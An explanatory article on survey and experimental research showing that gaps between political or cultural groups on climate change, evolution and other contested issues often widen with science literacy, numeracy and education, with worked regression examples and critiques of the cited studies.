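# Polarization that grows with expertise and scientific literacy

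## What does it mean for disagreement to grow with knowledge?

Polarization is knowledge-linked when the gap in belief between groups with opposed political, religious or cultural identities is wider among people who know more or reason better. Social scientists have found this pattern in surveys of the American public on a handful of contested questions about science and risk, especially climate change. Liberals and conservatives who do well on a quiz of basic science facts disagree more about climate change than those who do badly. The pattern is awkward for anyone who hopes that education will settle disputes about facts. It also raises a question about professional experts, who know far more than the ordinary survey respondent and still disagree. Economists disagree over policy, economists and ecologists over the limits of natural resources, and AI researchers over whether advanced systems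 could cause a catastrophe.

### The deficit model and the funnel

The hope that education will reduce disagreement about science rests on a theory that scholars call, somewhat pejoratively, the deficit model. According to this theory, people resist scientific findings and new technologies because they do not understand them, and would accept them if they had the facts.

The deficit model has some support as a claim about averages. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries and estimated how well scores on a factual quiz predicted favourable attitudes to science, holding age, sex and education constant. Across all topics, a person who scored one standard deviation higher on the quiz was 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. The figure was 0.14 for attitudes to science in general, about zero for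 genetically modified food, and slightly negative for environmental science. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used a survey of 144 countries and found a figure of 0.16 for general attitudes, with a positive relationship everywhere except Morocco. Its literacy score rests on only three questions, one of which was whether the respondent had ever heard of a vaccine. Its attitude questions were about whether science benefits people, which is different from whether a person accepts a particular finding.

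Several studies of American opinion found that the gap between liberals and conservatives is wider among people who know more science. The deficit model predicts the opposite. If ignorance keeps people from the expert view, then people who know the science should agree with the experts, and so with one another, whatever their politics. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, call the result a funnel pattern, because the lines for the two groups start close together and spread as education rises. On climate change, conservatives with more schooling were more likely to reject the scientific consensus than conservatives with less.

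### The pattern as an equation

Knowledge can raise acceptance of science on average and still widen the gap between groups. A regression equation keeps the two apart. Leaving out the constant and the usual controls, it reads:

belief = b1·identity + b2·knowledge + b3·identity×knowledge

Suppose that higher belief scores mean closer agreement with the scientific evidence and higher identity scores mean a more conservative identity. Identity and knowledge are both standardized, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. b1 is the effect of identity for a person of average knowledge, b2 is the effect of knowledge for a person of average identity, and b3, the interaction, is how much the effect of identity changes with each standard deviation increase in knowledge.

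The effect of identity at any level of knowledge is b1 + b3·knowledge. If b1 = -0.5 and b3 = -0.1, the effect at low knowledge (-1) is -0.5 + 0.1 = -0.4. A liberal and a conservative who are each one standard deviation from the middle, on opposite sides, are two units apart on identity, so the gap between them is 0.8. At high knowledge (+1), the effect is -0.6 and the gap is 1.2, which is 50% wider. If b3 were +0.1 instead, the gap would narrow from 1.2 at low knowledge to 0.8 at high knowledge, as the deficit model implies.

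The gap does not depend on b2 at all, because b2 lifts or lowers both sides equally. What b2 settles is the tilt of the funnel, as two versions of the example show:

| | Low knowledge (-1) | High knowledge (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal, b2 = 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Conservative, b2 = 0 | -0.4 | -0.6 |
| Gap | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Liberal, b2 = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Conservative, b2 = 0.2 | -0.6 | -0.4 |
| Gap | 0.8 | 1.2 |

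In the upper version, the better-informed conservative is further from the science than the less-informed one. In the lower version she is closer to it, and the gap widens only because the liberal has moved toward it faster. So finding that knowledgeable people are "more polarized" doesn't show whether knowledge makes either side less accurate.

Drummond and Fischhoff found both kinds of case when they fitted equations like these to the 2006 and 2010 waves of the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of American adults. On human evolution, people with higher science literacy were more likely on average to accept the science, but the gap between liberals and conservatives was also wider among them. On climate change, science literacy had no detectable average relationship with concern, but its interaction with political identity was clear. The climate equation rested on only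 141 respondents, so the size of that interaction is uncertain.

When the belief is a yes or no, as with evolution, researchers usually fit a logistic regression, whose coefficients act on the logarithm of the odds. The same b3 can then mean that the gap between groups widens by many percentage points or by few, depending on where the groups start. If 95 percent of a group already accept a claim, for example, that share can rise by at most 5 points.

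### Four different claims

People use the word "polarization" for several different things, and often take evidence for one as evidence for another. A main effect of knowledge (b2) means that informed people lean one way on average. An interaction (b3) means that identity divides informed people more than uninformed people. "Polarization" can also mean that opinion is two-peaked, with many people at each end and few in between, or that opinions are moving apart over time.

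DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996), in *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, made several of these distinctions when they asked whether Americans had really split into hostile camps. They treated polarization as both a state and a process, and they separately measured the spread of opinion, its two-peakedness and the differences between social groups. They used variance to measure spread and kurtosis to measure two-peakedness. Kurtosis is 0 for a bell curve, falls below 0 as the curve flattens, and approaches -2 when opinion gathers at two separate points.

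They also imagined a population in which everyone takes an extreme position on every issue and picks the side by flipping a coin. Opinion on each issue is then as two-peaked as possible, yet identity does not predict opinion, and b1 and b3 are both zero. Conversely, if two groups of equal size each have bell-shaped opinion with the same spread, and their averages lie less than two standard deviations apart, the combined population has a single peak. The gap between groups can therefore grow while the public as a whole still looks moderate.

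A single survey can show a main effect, an interaction or two peaks, but not change over time. DiMaggio and colleagues used some twenty years of repeated questions to study change in the public as a whole. Even repeated surveys do not establish that learning makes people's views diverge, because people who know more also differ from those who know less in many other ways. Drummond and Fischhoff leave open whether education causes any of the polarization they report. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people as they learn, or run an experiment.

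### What the studies count as knowledge

"Knowledge" can mean any of five quite different things, and disagreement that grows with one of them does not necessarily grow with another.

Science literacy is a score on a test of general scientific facts. Most versions of the test are based on the Oxford scale, a set of quiz questions that American and British researchers wrote in the late 1980s. Respondents say whether statements such as "lasers work by focusing sound waves" or "all radioactivity is man-made" are true or false (both are false). The General Social Survey version runs from 0 to 11. Allum and colleagues concede to critics that the scale's reliability is low and that many items are so easy that they barely distinguish between respondents.

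Numeracy is the ability to understand and use quantitative information. Researchers test it with short word problems, such as how many people in 1,000 will catch a disease if the chance of catching it is 10 percent. Cognitive reflection is the disposition to check an answer that comes quickly to mind. In the best-known test question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people must work out what the ball costs. The answer that comes quickly to mind is ten cents, but the correct answer is five cents. Neither test requires any knowledge of science, so both measure how people handle information more than how much they know. "Cognitive sophistication" is a common umbrella term for such measures of reasoning ability.

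Years or level of education is the easiest measure to collect, but also the crudest. Drummond and Fischhoff used a five-step scale from no high-school diploma to a graduate degree, and also recorded whether people had taken science courses both at school and in college. Such measures show what schooling people had but not how much they learned from it. Education also correlates with income, occupation and where people live, any of which might affect their politics.

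Topical knowledge is knowledge of the disputed subject itself. Surveys on biotechnology, for instance, include a true-or-false item stating that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while genetically modified ones do. For climate change, Drummond and Fischhoff used a five-question quiz on the polar regions, and scores on it were unrelated to the width of the political or religious gap. The contrast with general literacy is interesting if real, but five questions about the poles are a poor measure of climate science knowledge, and the small climate sample makes the null result weak evidence.

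General science literacy is also far short of expertise. A person can score 11 out of 11 with what a good school teaches by age sixteen, and the test doesn't cover how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Even among the general public, the subject of the knowledge matters. Adding up the coefficients that Allum and colleagues report gives a link of about 0.03 between general science knowledge and favourable attitudes to genetically modified food, against about 0.07 when the quiz is about biology and genetics. However, biology knowledge also predicted attitudes to environmental science better than general knowledge did, which they found strange. A finding that disagreement grows with science literacy therefore describes laypeople who know more or less school science. A national sample will contain too few geneticists or climatologists to show whether they also divide by identity.

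### Origins in political science

The idea that informed people are the most firmly partisan predates its application to science. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse described political opinions as belief systems that vary in "constraint", meaning how well one opinion predicts another. For example, a person's opinions are constrained if her view of premarital sex helps predict her view of abortion. According to *From political to democratic sophistication* (Steinmetz and Asbrock, 2025), Converse found that most citizens held narrow and scattered opinions, while a well-informed minority held stable, consistent opinions and stayed loyal to their parties. This contrast may have weakened since. Matt Grossmann, host of the podcast *The Science of Politics*, reports newer research in which the American public as a whole looks more ideologically consistent.

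John Zaller turned this into an account of how opinion changes. He argued that the effect of political awareness, roughly how much politics a person follows and takes in, depends on the signals that political leaders send. *The mainstream and polarization effects*, a chapter of *The nature and origins of mass opinion* (Zaller, 1992), opens with President Nixon's surprise announcement of wage and price controls in 1971, which commentators of all parties welcomed. Support among Republican activists jumped from 37 to 82 percent almost overnight. Democratic activists, who already tended to favour controls, hardly moved, and the public as a whole shifted by about 10 points. The comparison with the public is rough, since it included Democrats who had less reason to move. Attentive partisans on the two sides came together in this case because their leaders agreed. On Zaller's account, when leaders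 disagree, attentive partisans follow their own side's leaders more than others do, and so move further apart.

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, tested the idea in two laboratory experiments, which, unlike a single survey, could detect changes in attitude. They recruited 126 political science students for the first and 136 for the second, measured their attitudes to gun control or affirmative action, gave them arguments on both sides with instructions to be even-handed, and measured the attitudes again. They ranked the students by political sophistication using a 17-item quiz, with questions such as what share of Congress it takes to override a presidential veto. Taber and Lodge expected the sophisticated students to be more biased because they had more knowledge to use against arguments they disliked.

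To test for polarization, they regressed each student's later attitude on the earlier one. A slope above 1 means that students on both sides became more extreme. When students rated arguments about affirmative action, the slope was 1.27 for the most sophisticated third and 1.20 for the least sophisticated third, a small difference. The difference was larger when students chose which arguments on affirmative action to read (1.33 against 0.93). Each figure comes from about 40 students.

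The term "sophistication" poses a difficulty that carries over to the study of science. Converse used it to mean how a person's political ideas fit together, but Steinmetz and Asbrock show that later researchers mostly measured it with quizzes about officeholders and institutions, and that no standard test exists. A student who knows the rule on vetoes may not know much about gun violence. In 2012 the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues studied the question outside party politics, comparing ordinary Americans' science literacy and numeracy with how much risk they saw in climate change.

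## Are the scientifically literate more divided over climate change?

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, tested a version of the deficit model that they call the science comprehension thesis. This thesis holds that many people worry too little about climate change because they know little science and rely on quick intuition instead of analysis. If so, concern should rise with science literacy and numeracy. The gap between cultural groups should also narrow, because defenders of the thesis see following one's group as a shortcut for people who can't weigh the evidence themselves. The team favoured the rival view that people form beliefs about risk that fit their group's values, and that knowing more science does not stop them.

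### The 2012 study

In January 2010, 1,540 American adults answered an online survey through the polling firm Knowledge Networks, which recruits its panel to match the national population. They rated how much risk climate change poses to "human health, safety, or prosperity" on a scale from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extreme risk). The average rating was 5.7, and answers varied widely (standard deviation 3.4).

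Kahan and colleagues sorted people by cultural worldview rather than by party, using two scales that each had six statements to agree or disagree with. Someone who agrees that "we have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country" scores as more hierarchical and less egalitarian. Someone who agrees that "the government interferes far too much in our everyday lives" scores as more individualist and less communitarian. People in the top half of both scales count as hierarchical individualists, and people in the bottom half of both count as egalitarian communitarians. Anyone in the top half of one scale and the bottom half of the other belongs to neither group.

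These labels overlap with party but are not the same thing. The average hierarchical individualist was a slightly conservative independent who leaned Republican. Worldview predicted concern about climate change better than politics did. People one standard deviation from the average on both worldview scales differed in concern by 1.54 standard deviations from people equally far from the average in the opposite direction. The same comparison using party and ideology gave a difference of 1.09 standard deviations.

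The survey measured knowledge with eight questions on basic science and fourteen on numeracy. They ranged from easy to very hard. Most people (86 percent) knew that the centre of the Earth is hot, but only 12 percent solved the bat-and-ball problem, and 3 percent could work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer. The team combined all the answers into one scale because the two scores overlap too much for a regression to separate their effects. The scale therefore gives more weight to numeracy, and includes no questions about climate.

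Concern about climate change fell very slightly as science literacy (a correlation of -0.05) and numeracy (-0.09) rose. Part of the reason is that hierarchical individualists, who worry less about the climate, did a little better on the tests. They averaged 8.0 out of 14 on numeracy against 7.5 for egalitarian communitarians, and 6.3 out of 8 on science against 6.0. When the regression controlled for worldview, the coefficient on the combined score shrank from -0.09 to -0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

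Worldview mattered far more. Egalitarian communitarians rated the risk at 7.4 on average and hierarchical individualists at 3.15. Concern rose with the combined score among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell among hierarchical individualists (-0.12), so the gap was widest among people with the highest scores.

### How large is the widening?

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other. For test scores and climate concern, that share is 1.4 percent among hierarchical individualists and 0.6 percent among egalitarian communitarians, so knowing the test score of someone in either group would barely improve a guess about their concern. Worldview is a much better predictor. Adding the two worldview scales to the regression raised the share of variation explained from 1 to 30 percent. Adding the two interactions between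 worldview and knowledge raised it to 31 percent, and together they only just passed the usual test of statistical significance (F = 3.10, where the threshold is about 3.00).

However, variance explained can make a modest effect look negligible, so the table uses the published regression coefficients to estimate the gap between two people with opposite worldviews, each one standard deviation from the mean on both worldview scales. The figures are standard deviations above or below the average level of concern.

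| | Low literacy and numeracy (-1) | High literacy and numeracy (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Climate, egalitarian communitarian | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Climate, hierarchical individualist | -0.65 | -0.87 |
| Gap on climate | 1.38 | 1.66 |
| Nuclear power, egalitarian communitarian | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Nuclear power, hierarchical individualist | 0.03 | -0.71 |
| Gap on nuclear power | 0.50 | 0.86 |

On the 0 to 10 scale, the climate gap between hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians grows from about 4.7 points among the least informed to about 5.6 among the most informed. That increase of a fifth is noticeable, but the least informed are already five-sixths as divided as the most informed. Most of the widening comes from hierarchical individualists, among whom the informed are clearly less worried than the uninformed. Egalitarian communitarians' level of worry hardly varies with knowledge.

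The gap over nuclear power also widens, from about 1.5 points to 2.6, but here people of both worldviews worry less as their scores rise, and hierarchical individualists' worry falls faster. Informed egalitarian communitarians are further from their group's usual suspicion of nuclear power than uninformed ones. The widening gap is what we would expect if people used what they know to defend their group's position, but the fall in egalitarian communitarians' worry doesn't fit that explanation well.

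The pattern does not depend on the unusual worldview scales. Kahan and colleagues repeated the analysis with party and ideology, using a score that combined concern about climate and nuclear power, and the gap still widened with knowledge. The interaction between knowledge and conservatism was -0.10, about twice the size of either worldview interaction. Drummond and Fischhoff later found the same pattern for political identity in the General Social Survey, which also covers several other disputed topics.

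Actively open-minded thinking is the disposition to look for evidence and interpret it properly, including evidence against one's own view. *Perversions of open-minded thinking on climate change* (Hansen 2016), a blog post, quotes the abstract of a study by Kahan and Jonathan Corbin, which found that political polarization over human-caused climate change also rises with scores on a standard test of this trait. People who score well on this test also tend to do well on tests of science comprehension (the correlation is about 0.4), so the finding may partly repeat the result for science comprehension.

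### Knowing what scientists conclude, and believing it

The 2012 study had no questions about climate science, so it could not rule out that high-scoring sceptics had never learned what climate scientists conclude. Kahan examined this possibility in *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* (2015), using a survey of about 2,000 American adults in April and May 2014. Respondents took an 18-question test of general science comprehension and a separate test on climate science. They also said whether the Earth is getting warmer and, if so, whether human activity is the main cause.

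A liberal Democrat with average general comprehension had close to an 80 percent chance of saying that humans are causing warming, and a conservative Republican had less than a 20 percent chance. For people one standard deviation above average, the estimates were 90 and 13 percent. So the gap grew from about 60 points to 77, and conservatives with higher comprehension were slightly less likely than those with average comprehension to agree with the scientific view.

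Kahan's climate test mixed false alarming statements with true ones, because people who worry about the climate tend to agree with any alarming statement about it, true or false. A quiz with only true ones would have measured worry as much as knowledge. For example, it is true that human-caused warming will flood many coastal regions, but false that it will increase the risk of skin cancer. The hardest question was whether sea levels would rise if the ice cap at the North Pole melted. They would not, because that ice already floats. Someone with average climate knowledge had only about a 10 percent chance of getting this right.

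The other problem was that a sceptic might know the expected answer and refuse to give it, so Kahan began most of the questions with words such as "climate scientists believe that", a method he took from surveys on evolution. Among Americans with average science comprehension, about 80 percent of the less religious agree that humans developed from earlier species of animals, compared with about 30 percent of the more religious. When the statement opens with "according to the theory of evolution", the difference disappears.

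The device also seems to have worked for climate. Scores on the climate test had no meaningful relationship with political outlook, and people who said that humans are warming the planet did no better than those who attributed the warming to natural patterns or denied that it was happening. But the people who did best on the test were also the most divided over whether humans are the cause. Drummond and Fischhoff's short quiz on the polar regions did not show greater division among high scorers, but Kahan's test covers more of the subject.

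Kahan concludes that a question about belief in climate change measures a person's identity rather than her knowledge. He also makes the stronger claim that the public already understands well enough where scientists stand: "Everyone has gotten the memo". His own data support this only loosely. A conservative Republican of average climate knowledge had a better than 70 percent chance of saying that climate scientists expect coastal flooding. But she also had about a 70 percent chance of wrongly saying that they expect more skin cancer, and a liberal Democrat had about an 80 percent chance. Most people on both sides seem to have known that climate scientists are worried and guessed which harms they expect.

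Knowing what scientists tend to think is also different from knowing how much they agree. More than 97 percent of climate scientists accept that humans are causing climate change, but according to *The gateway (mis)belief model*, people often think the figure is lower. So someone could answer much of Kahan's test correctly while believing that the experts are still seriously divided.

The high scorers are more informative, because they could not have reached their scores by attributing every bad outcome to climate scientists. Ignorance of the scientists' conclusions is therefore a poor explanation for disagreement among them. But a conservative who knows what climate scientists think, and honestly believes they are mistaken or biased, would give the same answers as one who was only expressing an identity. Kahan considers such honest disbelief unlikely, because in other surveys people on both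 sides say that scientists agree with them. He also suggests, however, that those answers may themselves express identity, which would make them weak evidence of what anyone thinks of scientists. The 2014 survey can't show whether well-informed sceptics answer as they do out of loyalty to their group or distrust of the experts.

Kahan also describes southeast Florida, where people who disagreed about the cause of warming still agreed on what to do about its effects. A September 2013 survey of 1,466 residents of four counties there, including Miami-Dade, found that they were as polarized over climate change as the rest of the country, and most polarized at the highest levels of science literacy. Yet large majorities wanted local officials to help reduce the risk from rising seas, and the counties had adopted a joint plan with 110 measures. Kahan, who belonged to a team that advised the counties,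 thinks that people drew on what they knew in local planning but expressed which side they were on in the national debate. Another possible explanation is that people can want a sea wall without having any view on why the sea is rising.

The American surveys described here are old, dating from 2006 to 2014. The parties still disagree. *From reflexivity to anti-reflexivity* reports a 2024 survey of 890 registered voters by the Yale Program on Climate Communication, in which 93 percent of liberal Democrats but only 26 percent of conservative Republicans wanted clean energy to be a high or very high priority for the president and Congress. But these figures are about policy and aren't broken down by how much people know, so they can't show whether the gap between the parties grows more or less with knowledge than it did in 2014.

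### Outside the United States

Most early research on knowledge and climate opinion was American. To see whether the pattern holds elsewhere, Czarnek, Kossowska and Szwed (2020), in *Right-wing ideology reduces the effects of education on climate change beliefs*, used three international datasets. These covered about 35,000 people in 22 countries in 2016, about 43,000 people in 45 countries between 2005 and 2009, and 3,700 people in 25 countries. They measured knowledge only by education, and asked whether the link between education and climate opinion depends on a person's politics and on their country's human development index, which combines income, education and life expectancy.

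In Kahan's 2014 survey, better-informed American conservatives were further from the science than average ones. Outside the United States, Czarnek and colleagues mostly found that education went with greater acceptance of climate science on both the left and the right, but more strongly on the left. In the 2016 survey, education went with more awareness of climate change among both cultural liberals and cultural conservatives, but the coefficient was almost twice as large for liberals (0.30 against 0.16). Education also made a larger difference on the left than on the right to belief that humans cause climate change, and this gap was wider in more developed countries.

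The researchers repeated the analysis with carbon emissions per person in place of development. In the 45-country data, which measured how serious people think climate change is, more education in high-emission countries went with more concern on the left (0.07) but had no detectable association with concern on the right (0.01). In low-emission countries, it went with more concern on both sides, and the association was slightly stronger on the right (0.11, against 0.08 on the left). So in those countries the left-right gap does not widen with education as it does in the United States.

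Czarnek's own summary, *Education, political ideology, and climate change beliefs around the world*, reports that education very rarely lowers acceptance of climate change among people on the right. The United States is one of the exceptions. According to PsyPost's *The link between education and support for climate change is weaker* (2020), it was among only a few highly developed countries where educated people on the right were less accepting of climate change than uneducated ones. In Science in Poland's *Education and political views*, the team calls this the "educated right paradox" and says it is "very rare and mainly confined to the American context". In Poland, for example, political views made little difference to climate beliefs in 2016, and education mattered more.

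The international data are evidence against the idea that education generally makes conservatives less accepting of climate science. They don't refute knowledge-linked polarization, because the gap between left and right still widens wherever education makes more difference on the left than on the right. They also provide little evidence about science literacy or numeracy, since education is only a crude proxy for either.

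The political gap itself also seems to be smaller in much of the world. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* covers 60 countries and splits the participants in each into a more liberal and a more conservative half. Average belief in climate change differed between the halves by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the 2012 American study, the two cultural groups differed by about one and a quarter standard deviations, although that comparison leaves out everyone with a mixed worldview. Adjusting for age, gender, income and education barely changed the effect of ideology in the 60 countries (from -0.19 to -0.18), so differences in schooling between left and right don't explain the gap. But this calculation does not test whether the gap is wider among educated people.

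### Politicians and the people who elect them

*Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians* (Kotz, Giese and colleagues, 2026) compared 714 politicians with 18,281 ordinary citizens in Australia, Belgium, Czechia, Germany, Israel, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Norway between February 2022 and May 2023. Respondents rated their agreement that climate change is mostly due to human activity from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and placed themselves politically from 0 (left) to 10 (right).

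Among citizens, each step to the right went with a fall of 0.12 points in agreement. Among politicians, the fall was 0.35 points, nearly three times as steep. The model's averages for people one standard deviation to the left or right of the middle make the difference easier to see:

| | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 5.46 | 4.89 | 0.57 |
| Politicians | 6.21 | 4.53 | 1.68 |

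Kotz and colleagues also give the gap among politicians as 1.32, which does not match their averages or the slope. Left-wing politicians were more convinced than left-wing citizens, and right-wing politicians were less convinced than right-wing citizens, though right-wing politicians were still above the midpoint of the scale on average. The slope was steeper for politicians than for citizens in every country, but some national samples were tiny, such as Luxembourg's, which had 19 politicians.

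In Kahan's 2014 American survey, the correlation between political outlook and concern about global warming was -0.65. The nearest equivalents in the eight countries are -0.18 for citizens and -0.53 for politicians. The questions differ, and Kahan's measure of political outlook combined party with ideology, which strengthens the correlation. Allowing for these differences, the American public of 2014 looks more like the politicians in these countries than like their citizens.

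The study's most direct evidence on the question of knowledge is its result for education. Kotz and colleagues found no sign that ideology divides people with a university education more than people without one. The interaction was close to zero (p = 0.529, so a result at least this large would be common even if there were no interaction). The analysis included almost 19,000 people, so a small sample is not the obvious explanation. But the team measured education only by whether a person had been to university, and they acknowledge that such a crude measure could hide an effect. It also can't distinguish a physics graduate from a law graduate. The null result is in some tension with the international study of 2020, which found that education makes less difference on the right in highly developed countries. The two studies used different measures in different years, and I would not put much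 weight on either alone.

Politicians are much more divided than citizens, but this is not clear evidence that polarization grows with knowledge. These politicians may well know more about public affairs, but nobody tested their scientific literacy, and several other differences between the two groups could explain the gap.

One explanation is selection, because people with strong and consistent views are more likely to go into politics, and parties choose candidates who share their views. A moderately right-wing voter who accepts climate science may find it harder to become a candidate in a party whose members don't. This could produce a wide gap in parliament even if no politician ever changed her mind. Politicians also pay more attention to politics than most citizens. According to Zaller, attention makes partisans follow their own side's leaders more closely, and politicians work alongside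 those leaders every day.

Party discipline is another possible explanation. Kotz and colleagues point out that politicians face pressure from parties, voters and lobbyists, so their answers may reflect a public position instead of what they believe. For example, a minister whose party opposes climate measures has a reason to sound doubtful about the science, whatever she thinks in private. The politicians also answered with a researcher present, in person or remotely, while the citizens belonged to a commercial online panel.

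Among politicians, each step to the right was associated with a fall of 0.29 points in support for raising the price of air tickets. Kotz and colleagues' model attributed 0.19 points of this fall to weaker belief in human-caused climate change. Right-wing politicians may therefore oppose the policy largely because they doubt the science, but the numbers would be the same if they decided on the policy first and then stated a belief to match, as Kotz and colleagues concede.

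Formal education is not a promising explanation for the wider gap between left and right among politicians. Politicians are far more likely than citizens to have been to university (77 percent against 23), but the gap was no wider among graduates in general. To find out whether knowledge plays a part, researchers would have to test politicians on climate science and compare more and less knowledgeable members of the same party.

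## Which other contested issues show the pattern, and which do not?

Climate change could be a special case, so Drummond and Fischhoff compared six issues in the General Social Survey. The gap between liberals and conservatives was wider among more knowledgeable people on climate change, human evolution, the Big Bang and stem cell research, but not on nanotechnology or genetically modified food.

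### Six issues in the General Social Survey

For each issue, Drummond and Fischhoff combined three general measures of knowledge (level of education, science courses and science literacy) with two measures of identity, a seven-point political scale and a three-point religious one (liberal, moderate or fundamentalist). Because this gave 36 interactions to test, they discussed only results with a p-value below 0.01. Sixteen interactions met that threshold, and in all of them the political or religious gap was wider among people who knew more. None of the twelve interactions for nanotechnology and genetically modified food met even a threshold of 0.05.

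The table shows the interactions with political conservatism. A negative number means the gap widens with knowledge, and an asterisk marks a p-value below 0.01. The columns use different units, so effect sizes can't be compared across them.

| Issue | Level of education | Science courses | Science literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | -0.044* | -0.123* | -0.031* |
| Big Bang | -0.092* | -0.270* | -0.022 |
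| Human evolution | -0.081* | -0.269* | -0.037* |
| Climate change | -0.051 | -0.353* | -0.095* |
| Nanotechnology | 0.048 | 0.014 | 0.039 |
| Genetically modified food | 0.027 | -0.053 | 0.002 |

The figure of -0.269 for evolution and science courses is a logistic regression coefficient, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.764. The odds of accepting evolution are the chance that a person accepts it divided by the chance that they don't. Each step to the right on the political scale multiplies these odds by some number, and that number is 0.764 times as large for people who have taken science courses as for people who haven't.

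Suppose each step to the right multiplies the odds of accepting evolution by 0.9 among people who haven't taken the courses. Among people who have, each step multiplies the odds by 0.9 × 0.764, or about 0.69. If a person in each group starts with a 50 percent chance of accepting evolution, two steps to the right lower that chance to 45 percent without the courses and 32 percent with them. The effect compounds over the six steps from extremely liberal to extremely conservative, so the odds ratio between the two ends of the scale is about five times as large among people who have taken the courses.

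Drummond and Fischhoff's results are less uniform than their discussion suggests. They write that polarization was greater on all four issues among people with more education, more science courses and higher science literacy. But the interaction between conservatism and level of education is not significant for climate change, and the interaction between conservatism and science literacy is not significant for the Big Bang. The climate sample is small enough that a real interaction could have gone undetected. The two climate interactions that were significant are probably overestimates, because only large estimates reach significance in a small sample. Topical knowledge did not widen the gap over climate change or nanotechnology.

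Some of the questions also measured more than belief about facts. The stem cell question was about whether the government should fund the research, so a conservative who thinks the research is worthwhile but wants private companies to pay for it counts as disagreeing with the science. The questions on evolution and the Big Bang did not separate people's own beliefs from what they think scientists believe.

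Nanotechnology is an exception. Religious fundamentalists were less favourable to it than religious liberals, but the gap was no wider among educated people. Drummond and Fischhoff speculate that educated people are more likely to know when their political or religious community has taken a side, and that religious groups had not publicized their views on nanotechnology enough for most people to hear of them. This suggests that polarization grows with knowledge only after people come to associate a position on the issue with membership in their group.

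### Seventeen issues and a stricter test

Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres argue in *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication* that researchers have generalized from a few famous issues. They asked two samples of Americans (691 and 1,018 people) about 17 statements on topics from global warming to homeopathy. They measured cognitive sophistication by combining a cognitive reflection test, a scale of openness to evidence, and a test of whether people see profundity in randomly generated sentences such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events".

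In both parties, sophistication was mostly associated with the scientific position. Of the 68 correlations, covering 17 issues, two parties and two samples, 40 linked sophistication to pro-science belief, 22 were not significant and 6 linked it to anti-science belief. Three of those six concerned a statement about people who transition to another gender and then back. The other three were among Republicans in the second sample, on global warming, evolution and the Big Bang. Those three issues were the only ones on which sophistication correlated with belief in opposite directions in the two parties, and they did so only in that sample.

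Careless answers may partly explain those three reversals. Almost half of the second sample failed an attention check. The researchers had planned to exclude these people but kept them in the analysis. In that sample, people who rated nonsense as profound were also more likely to accept the Big Bang, evolution and global warming, which could happen if some respondents agreed with everything. However, the researchers report that correlations were very similar with and without the inattentive respondents.

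Whether these results contradict Drummond and Fischhoff's depends on the test. Identity-protective cognition is the theory that people reason in ways that keep their beliefs in line with their group's. Pennycook and colleagues count an issue as evidence for it only if sophistication moves the two parties in opposite directions. But the gap can also widen when sophistication moves only one party. Pennycook and colleagues found significant interactions between sophistication and party on 12 of the 17 issues. The table gives their correlations between sophistication and pro-science belief for seven of the issues.

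| Issue | Democrats, sample 1 | Republicans, sample 1 | Democrats, sample 2 | Republicans, sample 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming | 0.30 | -0.04 | 0.40 | -0.16 |
| Evolution | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.27 | -0.15 |
| Big Bang | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.21 | -0.21 |
| Whether a person's sex can be ambiguous | 0.37 | -0.02 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Whether sexism explains the gender wage gap | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
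| Vaccine safety | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Genetically modified food | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

On the first five issues, sophistication is associated with pro-science belief much more strongly in the party that already accepts the claim more, so the gap between the parties widens as sophistication rises in both samples. (On the wage gap, the researchers treat the answer that Republicans tend to give as the scientific one. That is debatable, but the gap between the parties is the same size whichever answer is right.) These five were also the only issues in the first sample on which political ideology had more than a weak correlation with belief. Most of the other twelve issues had little political disagreement for knowledge to widen.

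Pennycook and colleagues also ran two experiments on climate change. They asked people to rate their agreement with six arguments, three for and three against the idea that humans are causing harmful warming, and told half of them to view the arguments "through a political lens". If sophisticated people use their skill to defend their party, this instruction should widen the gap between parties most among them.

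The second experiment, with 911 people, shows the opposite. The coefficients imply that, without the instruction, people who got every reflection question wrong favoured arguments that suited their party by about 6 points out of 100, and people who got every question right did so by about 38. With the instruction, the figures were 16 and 21, so it made unreflective people more partisan and reflective people less so. The first experiment's results were in the same direction but less clear. This is evidence against a simple version of the theory, though reflective people may have noticed what they were being asked to do and resisted it. The 38-point gap without the instruction is still large, and is consistent with the surveys on climate change.

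### Immigration, inequality and COVID-19

The pattern extends beyond science and beyond the United States. In *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy*, Savadori, Dickson and colleagues (2022) surveyed 551 residents of the northern Italian city of Trento in spring 2019. They sorted people into egalitarian communitarians and hierarchical individualists, as in the 2012 American climate study, and averaged their answers to 13 questions about immigration into a score from 1 to 5, with higher scores more favourable to immigration. The gap between the two groups widened with numeracy, with science literacy and with knowledge of economics.

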